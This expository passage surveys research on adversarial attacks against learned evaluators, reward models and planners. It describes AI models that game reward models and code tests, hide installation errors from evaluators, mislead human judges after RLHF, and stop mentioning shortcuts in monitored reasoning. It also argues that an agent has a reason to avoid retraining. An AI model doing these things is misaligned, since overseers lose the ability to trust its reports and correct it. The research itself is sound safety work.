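A printed patch still lets an attacker display almost any pattern. The attacker in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) has much less freedom. It controls one robot in a simulated two-player game and can influence the other robot, the victim, only by moving. It can't tamper with the victim's sensors, and it sees the victim's actions but not the network that produces them.

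The victims were existing policies that had learned by playing against copies of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim, so the attacker could treat it as part of the environment and solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward for winning. They trained the attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

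In one game, a human-shaped runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker wins 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker wins 86% of the time without standing up. It falls and lies in a contorted position, and the runner falls too, although the blocker never touches it.

Gleave and colleagues confirmed the cause by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value, so the runner could not see where the blocker was.

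| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker wins | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker wins | 86% | About 1% |

Blinding the runner makes it do worse against a normal opponent but far better against the adversary, so the adversary must be winning through what the runner observes.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result. A blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp both won less than 1% of the time, though the runner had trained against neither. The random blocker also produced activations in the runner's network almost as unusual as those the adversary produced. The search had found a rare kind of unfamiliar behavior that could beat the runner.

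The rules of a game can weaken the attack. In sumo wrestling between human-shaped robots, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary can't lie down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of matches, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less than normal opponents did. Gleave told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the simulator also limits the adversary, since joints bend only so far and limbs can't pass through each other.

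The number of dimensions the attacker controls also seemed to matter. In the sumo game, the victim sees 24 numbers for the joints of a human-shaped opponent. In a version with four-legged "ants", it sees 15, and the adversary won much less often. This fits the idea that more dimensions give an attacker more room to find an attack, but Gleave pointed out to Filan that ants are also steadier on their feet. Even 24 numbers is far fewer than the pixels in a picture, and the attacker could choose only values that a real body could produce.

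Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so it relied on physical contact instead of confusion.

These experiments are strong evidence that natural, physically possible observations can be adversarial. They are less direct evidence about planners, because the adversary was rewarded for defeating its victim and the victims did not plan ahead. Gleave expected a victim that searches ahead to be harder to fool, since it can see the consequences of a foolish move. Later results with KataGo partly supported this expectation, as extra search made it harder to beat but still left it vulnerable.

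### Physics as the world model knows it

A planner searches the futures that its world model predicts, including any that are physically impossible, so physics restrains the search only as far as the world model has learned it. If the world model wrongly predicts that a robot's arm can pass through a table, the planner may choose a plan because the value model gives a high score to the result on the other side. Physics will stop the arm from getting there, but the arm will still hit the table.

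Tian and colleagues found on the Cube task that limiting the planner to familiar actions is not enough to protect the value model, because a model can mispredict the outcome of a sequence of ordinary actions.

Attackers depend on imperfect models too. Athalye and colleagues could only approximate the effects of lighting, cameras and printers, though their approximation was good enough. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on a small model car fooled image models 66% to 73% of the time, less often than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. An attacker's error about physics makes the attack fail and the target safer, whereas a planner's owner suffers when a wrong model makes the plan fail.

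A more accurate world model prevents such failures, but it doesn't correct the value model. The planner stops searching impossible futures and searches more of the possible ones, including any that the value model overrates.

### Text has almost no physics

For a language model trained against a reward model, the feasible set is nearly everything the reward model can take as input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the language model can write any of 10^10,240 possible responses of 2,048 tokens. The reward model receives exactly the tokens that the language model wrote, with no camera or printer to blur them. Once training had made it likely, the winning gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found was therefore as easy to produce as a good answer.

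One small constraint remains because tokens are discrete. An attacker can change a pixel slightly along a gradient but can't do that to a word, so gradient attacks are harder on text. The rest of the protection comes from the language model's learned tendencies and from penalties for departing from them, such as a limit on KL divergence. Long training can weaken the tendencies and developers can loosen the limits, so neither protects as reliably as physical law.

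Language models that act through other software are a mixed case. A model can write any booking request, but the airline's system determines whether the flight is booked. This limit protects the evaluator only if the evaluator checks the airline's records. If it reads only the model's report, the model can write that the flight was booked when it wasn't.

### New abilities bring new inputs

A planner has more feasible plans when it gets more tools, money, time or skill. If all the old plans remain feasible, the highest available score can't fall, and neither can the highest available true value. But the true value of the plan the planner chooses can rise or fall.

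For example, the agent whose value model can't tell diamonds from Liemonds makes diamonds when it lacks the equipment to make Liemonds, so its value model looks reliable. Once it can buy that equipment, it switches to Liemonds, even though neither its value model nor its search has changed. Even thorough tests of the weaker agent could not have included a plan that only the stronger agent could carry out.

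Developers could instead keep the feasible set small by letting the planner choose only from a fixed list. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) studied four driving planners that score a fixed set of candidate trajectories, up to 16,384 of them, and pick the one with the highest score. Such a planner can't invent a bizarre maneuver. But attacks that changed each pixel value in the front camera's image by at most 8/255 could still make all four planners choose unsafe trajectories, and caused collisions in 26% to 51% of test scenarios.

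A useful list of plans must include hard braking and sharp turns, which are right in some situations and dangerous in others, so a short list protects a planner only if every plan on it is acceptable whenever the planner might choose it. The attackers here had full access to the models and could edit the camera feed, which a planner can't do by driving. The result shows that small scoring errors can make a restricted planner dangerous, but not how often a planner would encounter such errors without an attacker.

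## Is the evaluator deceived about the world, or is the world itself bad?

A planner can act on an inflated score for three reasons. Its world model may predict an outcome that doesn't happen. Its sensors may give the evaluator misleading information about the outcome that does happen. Or the evaluator may have accurate information about the outcome and still score it too high.

These errors add up to the total overrating. For any plan, let

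- A be the score the planner expects,
- B be the score the evaluator gives to what its sensors show once the agent has carried out the plan,
- C be the score it would give if it knew every fact about the outcome, and
- D be the outcome's true value.

Then

A − D = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D)

Here A − B is the prediction error, B − C the observation error and C − D the value error.

### Three ways to miss a million dollars

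The online exchange about Liemonds also discussed an agent whose developers want it to make a million dollars. Suppose its value model awards one point per dollar, and the agent checks its wealth by reading its bank's display and counting its cash. It considers three plans:

- Open a restaurant, which the agent expects to earn a million dollars but which will fail.
- Tamper with the bank's display so that it shows a million dollars, although the account is empty.
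- Print a million dollars in counterfeit notes, which the value model counts as money even when it knows where they came from.

| Plan | Expected score (A) | Score from the sensors (B) | Score with full knowledge (C) | True value (D) | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 1 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | Prediction |
| Tampered display | 1 million | 1 million | 0 | 0 | Observation |
| Counterfeit notes | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 0 | Value |

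The planner expects the same score from all three plans, and all three are worthless.

An adversarial image is most like the tampered display. The panda in an altered photograph is still a panda, but the classifier misidentifies it. Tampering with the display likewise leaves the account unchanged, so the whole gain in score is error. An agent that prints counterfeit notes does change what its value model scores. The notes exist and the agent perceives them correctly, but its developers didn't want them, so scoring them highly is a value error, as it was with liemonds.

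Under the broad definition, the notes could still count as an adversarial example, because the value model has arguably misclassified them as money, and the search that finds them is no different from an attacker's. But misleading observations and wrong values need different remedies. One can distinguish them by giving the evaluator every fact about the outcome. If its score falls, the observations were misleading, and if it stays the same, the values are wrong.

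The same event can deceive one evaluator but not another, depending on what each one values. Suppose a thief replaces a diamond with a fake that looks identical on camera. If an evaluator values only real diamonds, the fake has deceived it, and a jeweler's report would lower its score. If it values anything that looks like a diamond, it has not been deceived, and the report would not change its score.

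### How each error comes to light

An agent can detect a prediction error by itself by comparing the score it predicted with the score it got. The restaurant's failure also becomes a training example for the agent's world model without anyone labeling it. The planners tested in simulators mostly exploited prediction errors, which is why replanning could hide so many of them.

A tampered display doesn't surprise the agent, because it shows exactly what the agent expected. The agent needs another source of information to discover the error, such as a call to the bank or an attempt to withdraw the money. Suppose one plan in a thousand fools any given sensor, and two sensors fail independently. Among 9,000 plans chosen at random, about nine would fool a single sensor, but there is about a 1% chance that any would fool both. The protection is weaker when a planner's score depends on both sensors,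 because its search favors plans that fool both, as it does with ensembles of evaluators.

Extra sensors don't help with the counterfeit notes. They only confirm that the notes are there, as the agent predicted, so the agent gets no evidence that it has made a mistake. Its developers can see that something is wrong, but only because they judge the outcome by a different standard.

People can be in the same position. In the Liemond exchange, one participant imagined a person who cares about saving lives and decides to help people freeze their heads, so that their minds can later run in a pleasant computer simulation. Evolution shaped that person's concern for others, but uploaded minds have no genes, so the plan is a mistake by the standard of genetic fitness. The person may know all this and still think the plan saves lives.

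### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Most of the experimental evidence on deceived evaluators comes from training on human feedback, where the evaluators are people or models that imitate them. In an early case from 2017, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators knew what grasping was but couldn't see that the hand wasn't doing it.

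Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed this problem mathematically. Let G be the true value of a course of events, and G_obs the value that the evaluators expect after seeing part of it. The overestimation error E⁺ is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise. The underestimation error E⁻ is G − G_obs when that is positive and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure, each relative to some reference policy:

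- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average E⁺ than the reference policy and looks better to the evaluators.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average E⁻ than the reference policy but a lower true value.

Overjustification leaves the evaluators better informed, but informing them uses resources that are needed for other things. In one of the paper's examples, a doctoral student has an hour a week with an adviser and could explain last week's work in 15 minutes. If the student spends the full hour on it, the adviser learns more about the work, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

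Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these failures must occur under certain conditions. What the evaluators see must depend only on what happens, with no randomness. Training must find a policy that looks as good as possible to them, and that policy must not be truly optimal. The comparison is with a truly optimal policy that looks less good. The result follows in three steps:

1. On average, a policy's apparent value exceeds its true value by E⁺ − E⁻.
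2. The trained policy looks better than the optimal one but is truly worse, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger.
3. Therefore its E⁺ is larger, its E⁻ is smaller, or both. A larger E⁺ together with a better appearance is deceptive inflation. A smaller E⁻ together with a lower true value is overjustification.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and the evaluators see only a log. The agent can install a package normally, install it with error messages switched off, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention the package, the evaluators can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

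Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10 points, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −8, because nobody knows there is something to repair. Skipping the package is worth 0. A normal attempt then averages 2.5 points, and an attempt with hidden errors averages 1.

If the evaluators think a silent log hides a failure with probability p, a silent log looks worth −8p to them. The attempt with hidden errors therefore looks worth 5 − 4p on average. This is more than 2.5 when p is below 0.625, so training will favor hiding the errors in that range. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of this task, the trained agent switched between hiding errors and normal logging exactly where their theory predicted.

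Suspicion can also do harm. In another of their examples, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. Evaluators who suspect that the agent skipped the work will reward it for overjustification, which here means producing a long, detailed log that they would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by building the evaluators' beliefs into the learning process. In four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, this method found the optimal policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because the evaluators' choices didn't contain enough information to work out the true values. The method also requires knowing what the evaluators believe, which can differ from person to person.

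### Wrong answers that became more convincing

People can also misjudge something in plain view if they don't have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval, makes this worse. They used two small language models with about 7 billion parameters each, and nobody instructed or designed the models to mislead.

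In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways. One reward model imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly rely on a few simple tests.

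| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more correct. With the specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the wrong outputs were.

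The evaluators hadn't become careless. On the reading task they used their full three minutes both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after training, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the likely cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

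The trained reading model made up more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. Its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators typically needed just one test to catch that model's mistakes.

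These are observation errors, because the evaluators had the right standard and would have changed their minds if they had known more. Groups of people with no time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so careful checking could expose the errors, though it would take more people and time.

The results also show how a second evaluator can fail. People are a good check on the reward model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers, because any reader would reject the gibberish. But in the programming task, people's judgments had a correlation of 0.59 with the two-test reward, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another, and only 0.49 with whether a program really worked. A model that learned to exploit the reward was therefore likely to mislead people too.

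Looking inside the model didn't solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, but it did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead by itself. A similar probe had achieved an AUROC of 99.3% at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

The time limits were tight and the models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but people also give them tasks that are harder to check.

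### Training on visible reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Training can corrupt this extra source of observations. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any product, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

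During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough calculation, suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, 89 were mentioned and 11 were not. By the end it took 126, of which 80 were mentioned and 46 were not. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10% improvement, although the total had risen and the unmentioned ones had quadrupled.

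In a comparable run that removed this pressure by hiding the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout training. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. It doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, since training may have just made such text rarer. The result still resembles what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, because the model's conduct appeared to improve while it was getting worse.

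Some models may also be able to control what their written reasoning shows. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at this. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it didn't exist yet.

### Scoring the account instead of the display

The obvious remedy for observation errors is to have the evaluator score what the world model predicts will happen, not what the sensors will show. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when an agent has a reason to interfere with the process that produces its reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the reward function's input, and describes design principles that remove the incentive for each.

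Suppose, for example, that the million-dollar agent considers tampering with the bank's display, and its world model correctly predicts that the display will show one million while the account holds nothing. The plan gets a million points if the value model scores the display and zero if it scores the account.

The agent might instead consider rewriting its own value model to give an empty account a high score. If it rates this plan with its current value model, the plan again gets zero, because the account would still be empty. The rewritten model's high score doesn't affect the choice, because the agent chooses its plan before the rewriting.

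For this to work, the world model has to represent the account separately from the display, and the value model has to be able to find the account in that representation. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the difficulty with a diamond in a vault. A machine-learning system is excellent at predicting what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The predicted pictures can be the same whether the diamond stays in the vault, someone tampers with the cameras, or someone leaves a fake in its place. ARC wants to know which of these the system predicts.

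Ordinary training can't easily solve this. Suppose developers train a second model, a reporter, to read the first system's internal activations and output whether the diamond is there. People label the training examples by watching the cameras. An honest reporter outputs whether the diamond is really there, while a flawed one outputs whether a person watching the cameras would think so. The two give the same answer whenever nobody has tampered, so those examples can't distinguish them. If the training data include a case of tampering that fooled the people labeling it, the label is wrong and favors the flawed reporter.

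Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to reveal what it knows about the world beyond what people can observe. Lang and colleagues described it as an unsolved problem in 2024. ARC proposes checking whether the system predicts a normal picture for its usual internal reasons or for unusual ones. This could reveal that a case is different even if nobody has labeled it.

A complete solution would remove observation errors but not value errors. An agent that knows every fact about its counterfeit notes, including who printed them, would still give them a million points if its value model counts them as money.

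One participant in the Liemond exchange doubted that such an agent would arise. To plan a counterfeiting operation, the agent's world model would need to distinguish counterfeit money from earned money. The value model receives the same information, so it would be odd if only the world model learned to use it. Another participant replied that a value model only has to output a number for each state. If its training never included counterfeit money, nothing taught it to give counterfeit money a low score.

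Evidence from reward models supports the reply. The model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers had the whole text as input, including everything that marked it as gibberish, but gave that information too little weight. A learned evaluator can therefore badly misjudge something it observes completely, though this result doesn't show how often a capable agent would seek out such errors in its own values.

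Rating plans by the current value model can also make a value error harder to correct. Suppose the developers offer to retrain the agent so that it no longer counts counterfeit notes as money. The retrained agent would stop printing them, and the current value model gives a future with fewer notes a lower score. An agent that takes this into account therefore has a reason to avoid the retraining.

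## How much does adversarial training harden learned evaluators?

Adversarial training lets developers find an evaluator's errors and correct them through training before a planner or policy exploits them. It has made image classifiers, reward models and world models harder to fool, but new attacks have usually exposed more errors.

### Attack, label, retrain

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem inside another:

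minimize over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner problem is the attack, a search for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to choose parameters θ that keep the loss low even after the attack. Training alternates between the two:

1. Attack the current network to find inputs that it gets wrong.
2. Attach the correct label to each of those inputs.
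3. Train the network on them, then attack the new version.

The second step requires no new labels for slightly altered pictures, because they keep their original ones, but for a reward model or value model someone has to work out the true value of each input the attack finds.

If the loss is low for every permitted change to a picture, none of those changes can be a successful attack. But a gradient search for the worst change may miss it. To test their search, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around the same picture. The final losses were all similar, so they conjectured that other gradient attacks would not do much better, though they could not rule out rare changes that are far worse.

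In 2017 an adversarially trained network classified 46% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. The top entry in the RobustBench ranking from about 2024, in a copy kept by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, got 71.07% right. By 2026 the best figure had reached 73.71%. The two later figures come from AutoAttack, which combines four attack methods (*VanillaBench*, 2026), so they aren't strictly comparable with the first. An attacker can still make the 2026 leader misclassify about one in five of the pictures it normally gets right.

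A network's accuracy without an attack is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces ranking data from March 2026 in which one network scores 93.69% without an attack and 63.89% under attack, while another scores 88.74% and 66.10%.

### Ten years of broken defenses

In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that his field had produced over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on this one problem. Many published defenses did not work, which he demonstrated with one from a top computer security conference. Its classifier got 92% of pictures right without an attack. When Carlini ran the inventors' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures tested. He then reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

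Image classifiers should be the easiest case to check, because people agree on what counts as a mistake and gradients make attacks easy to run. By contrast, no formula determines whether a language model has explained how to build a bomb. In a talk, Carlini accepted that text might be easier to defend than images because it gives an attacker fewer choices, but he doubted that anyone could tell whether a defense had worked. He advised against alignment plans that require solving adversarial examples.

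### Reward models trained on their own exploits

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, avoid the cost of human labels by using a second reward model as a rough substitute for the true value. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses y to a request x that

maximize R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x)

Here R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is the second reward model, and T(x) is the average score R₁ gives ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues tried weights λ of 8, 10 and 12.

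The weight λ has to be large because two reward models may both score a response well but give it different scores. Suppose one response scores 5 on R₁ and 2 on R₂, and another scores 0.5 and −2. If λ is 1, the attacker's objective, R₁ − λR₂, is higher for the first response (3 versus 2.5), although both models score it well. If λ is 10, the objective is higher for the second (20.5 versus −15). In one test, setting the weights equal cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

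They attacked three leading reward models. An attack counted as successful if the reward model preferred the attacker's response but people preferred the alternative. For comparison, they also trained a policy against each reward model in the usual way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Reward model | Success of the Adv-RM attack | Success of ordinary training carried too far |
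|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

Each figure comes from only about 50 examples, but the gap is large. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the request. Llama-Nemotron accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest model gave high scores to responses without punctuation.

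To harden a reward model, they paired each adversarial response with an above-average ordinary response to the same request and labeled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked that model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a normal one. In the tests where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later or milder decline. The whole process took three times as much computing power as ordinary training. Using more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

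The method misses errors that both reward models share. If both overrate a padded response at 3 points, the attacker's objective at λ = 10 is 3 − 10 × 3 = −27, so the search avoids padding. Adv-RM's attacks transferred weakly or not at all between reward models, much like Nakkiran's attack on image classifiers, which also avoided shared errors.

### Several kinds of attack at once

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. They studied reward models and the models that search engines use to find and rank passages. Three of their attacks on reward models edited a response that people had rejected until it outscored the preferred one. The edits were simple changes such as typos and repeated words, word swaps guided by gradients, or natural-sounding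 swaps suggested by a language model. The search could try 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. A fourth attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeded if the score went up.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural-sounding swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Against simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
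| Against gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Against inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combined training used all three of these methods plus small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. It did not include natural-sounding swaps. It slowed attacks that used them, raising the average number of steps from 49 to 83, but hardly changed their success rate, which was still 97%. For the models that rank search results, training against inserted sentences even made the word-level attacks slightly more successful.

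Tamber and colleagues then trained policies against the reward models and used a language model to compare the policies' outputs on two sets of test requests. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy from the hardened reward model won 46.3% of comparisons, the policy from the ordinary one won 42.6%, and the rest were ties. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These differences are statistically significant but small. The policies trained against hardened reward models also stayed closer to their starting point, as measured by KL divergence per token.

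### A hacker and an auditor

Another approach leaves the reward model alone and trains a detector to watch it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other. The hacker is a language model that tries to score highly without getting caught, and the auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The hacker maximizes

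R(x, y) + λ · log A(x, y) − β · KL

where R is the reward and KL is the divergence from the hacker's starting policy. The logarithm is zero when the auditor is sure that a response is genuine and falls steeply as it becomes suspicious.

Beigi and colleagues then freeze the auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward R · A^γ. Among high-scoring responses, the auditor's estimate A averaged 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a genuine response with an average estimate keeps 79% of its reward, while an exploit with an average estimate keeps 4%.

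They tested three ways of exploiting a reward model: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding, and gaming the tests that check computer code. These are the results for one language model with 8 billion parameters:

| | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary policy training | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
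| With Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| With a reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| With the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share. This explanation is consistent with the blind spot in Adv-RM's objective. The auditor also beat a reward model retrained on the same hacker's responses, so better attacks explain only part of the auditor's advantage.

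An auditor trained only on sycophancy cut the average response from 347 tokens to 178, close to the 162 reached with an auditor trained on length. But it reduced test gaming only from 61% to 48%, while an auditor trained on code reduced it to 20%. Exploits also spread, as a hacker rewarded only for gaming code tests increased its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

The auditor stays frozen while the policy trains, on the reasoning that an ordinary policy puts less pressure on it than the hacker did. That seems plausible for short training runs, but a new hacker trained against the frozen auditor would be a much harder test.

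### World models that are harder to exploit

For planners, Agrawal and colleagues apply the min-max objective to the world model. Their method, Adversarial World Modeling, solves

minimize over θ the average of [ max ‖f̂(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² over small changes δ_z and δ_a ]

where z is the encoded current state, a is the action and z′ is the recorded next state. The attack is the fast gradient sign method.

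They also tried a more literal version of the attack, label and retrain procedure. They let a gradient-based planner make plans, ran those plans in the simulator to get the true results, and trained the world model on those results. The table compares success rates with replanning. The cross-entropy method (CEM) used the original world model.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Trained on the planner's own plans | Adversarially trained | CEM |
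|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | Not tried | 76% | 66% |

Training on correct labels for the planner's own mistakes made no difference on two of the three tasks. Adversarial training worked better even though its labels are inexact. It changes the action but keeps the recorded next state as the target, although the new action would lead to a slightly different state. This teaches the world model to respond smoothly to small changes, and on Push-T it removed many of the false optima where a gradient search can get stuck. The gain may therefore come more from a smoother search than from removing particular errors.

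An outsider can also attack a planner through its camera. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) designed two such attacks that make small changes to the pixels. One makes the world model start from the wrong state. The other makes it mispredict the effects of actions, for example by predicting the reverse of what they do.

Their main theoretical result concerns the encoder, which turns an image into the numbers that the predictor uses. If an attacker can make images of two different states produce the same numbers, the predictor cannot tell them apart, however well its developers train it. In line with this, the attacks worked on a version of DINO-WM whose predictor already had adversarial training.

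Rathbun and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to give an altered image the same encoding as the original. In one test, a world model compared two action sequences, one suited to the real state and one to the state the attacker wanted it to perceive. Under attack, the original model rated the wrong sequence higher in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. With the new encoder, the rate fell to 7% to 15%. Planning performance recovered almost completely with DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, but only partly with Cosmos 3, a large model trained on real robot data.

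A planner can't edit its camera's pixels, so resistance to these attacks doesn't directly protect it from its own search. Both projects also hardened only world models, so any errors in the value model remain.

### Go programs that kept losing

Go should be a favorable case for adversarial training. The rules determine the correct result of every finished game, an attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and people easily learn to defend against the ring-capturing trick that beat KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

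In the first defense, KataGo's developer began in December 2022 to start a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions that contained the trick. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. In the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that adversary. The third replaced the program's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design had caused the weakness.

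They then trained new adversaries and tested them against each defended program, which searched for between 512 and 65,536 visits per move.

| Defense | New attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024, with examples of both attacks above | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
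| Nine rounds | Ring, by the same adversary after more training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended program, and after nine rounds the separately trained adversary won only 4% against the defended one. But attacking still took little computing power. That adversary used less than 5% of what had gone into the defended program, and the one that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits used 26%.

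Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. People see these variations as much the same and find them about equally easy to stop. Adversarial training had taught the program to recognize particular attacks but not the general idea behind them, so learning about one shape of ring did not reliably help it against another.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. But in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them.

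### A filter meant never to fail

A classifier that screens for disasters has to work nearly every time. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied a harmless stand-in for this problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured.

Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifier in three rounds. First, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. Then GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples so far.

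| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a missed injury, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a missed injury, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary story continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The remaining failures were often less blatant. The worst sampled failure from the original classifier involved a character losing a hand, while the worst from the final one only implied that someone had died earlier. But by searching differently from the contractors, the researchers found more direct injuries that the final classifier missed.

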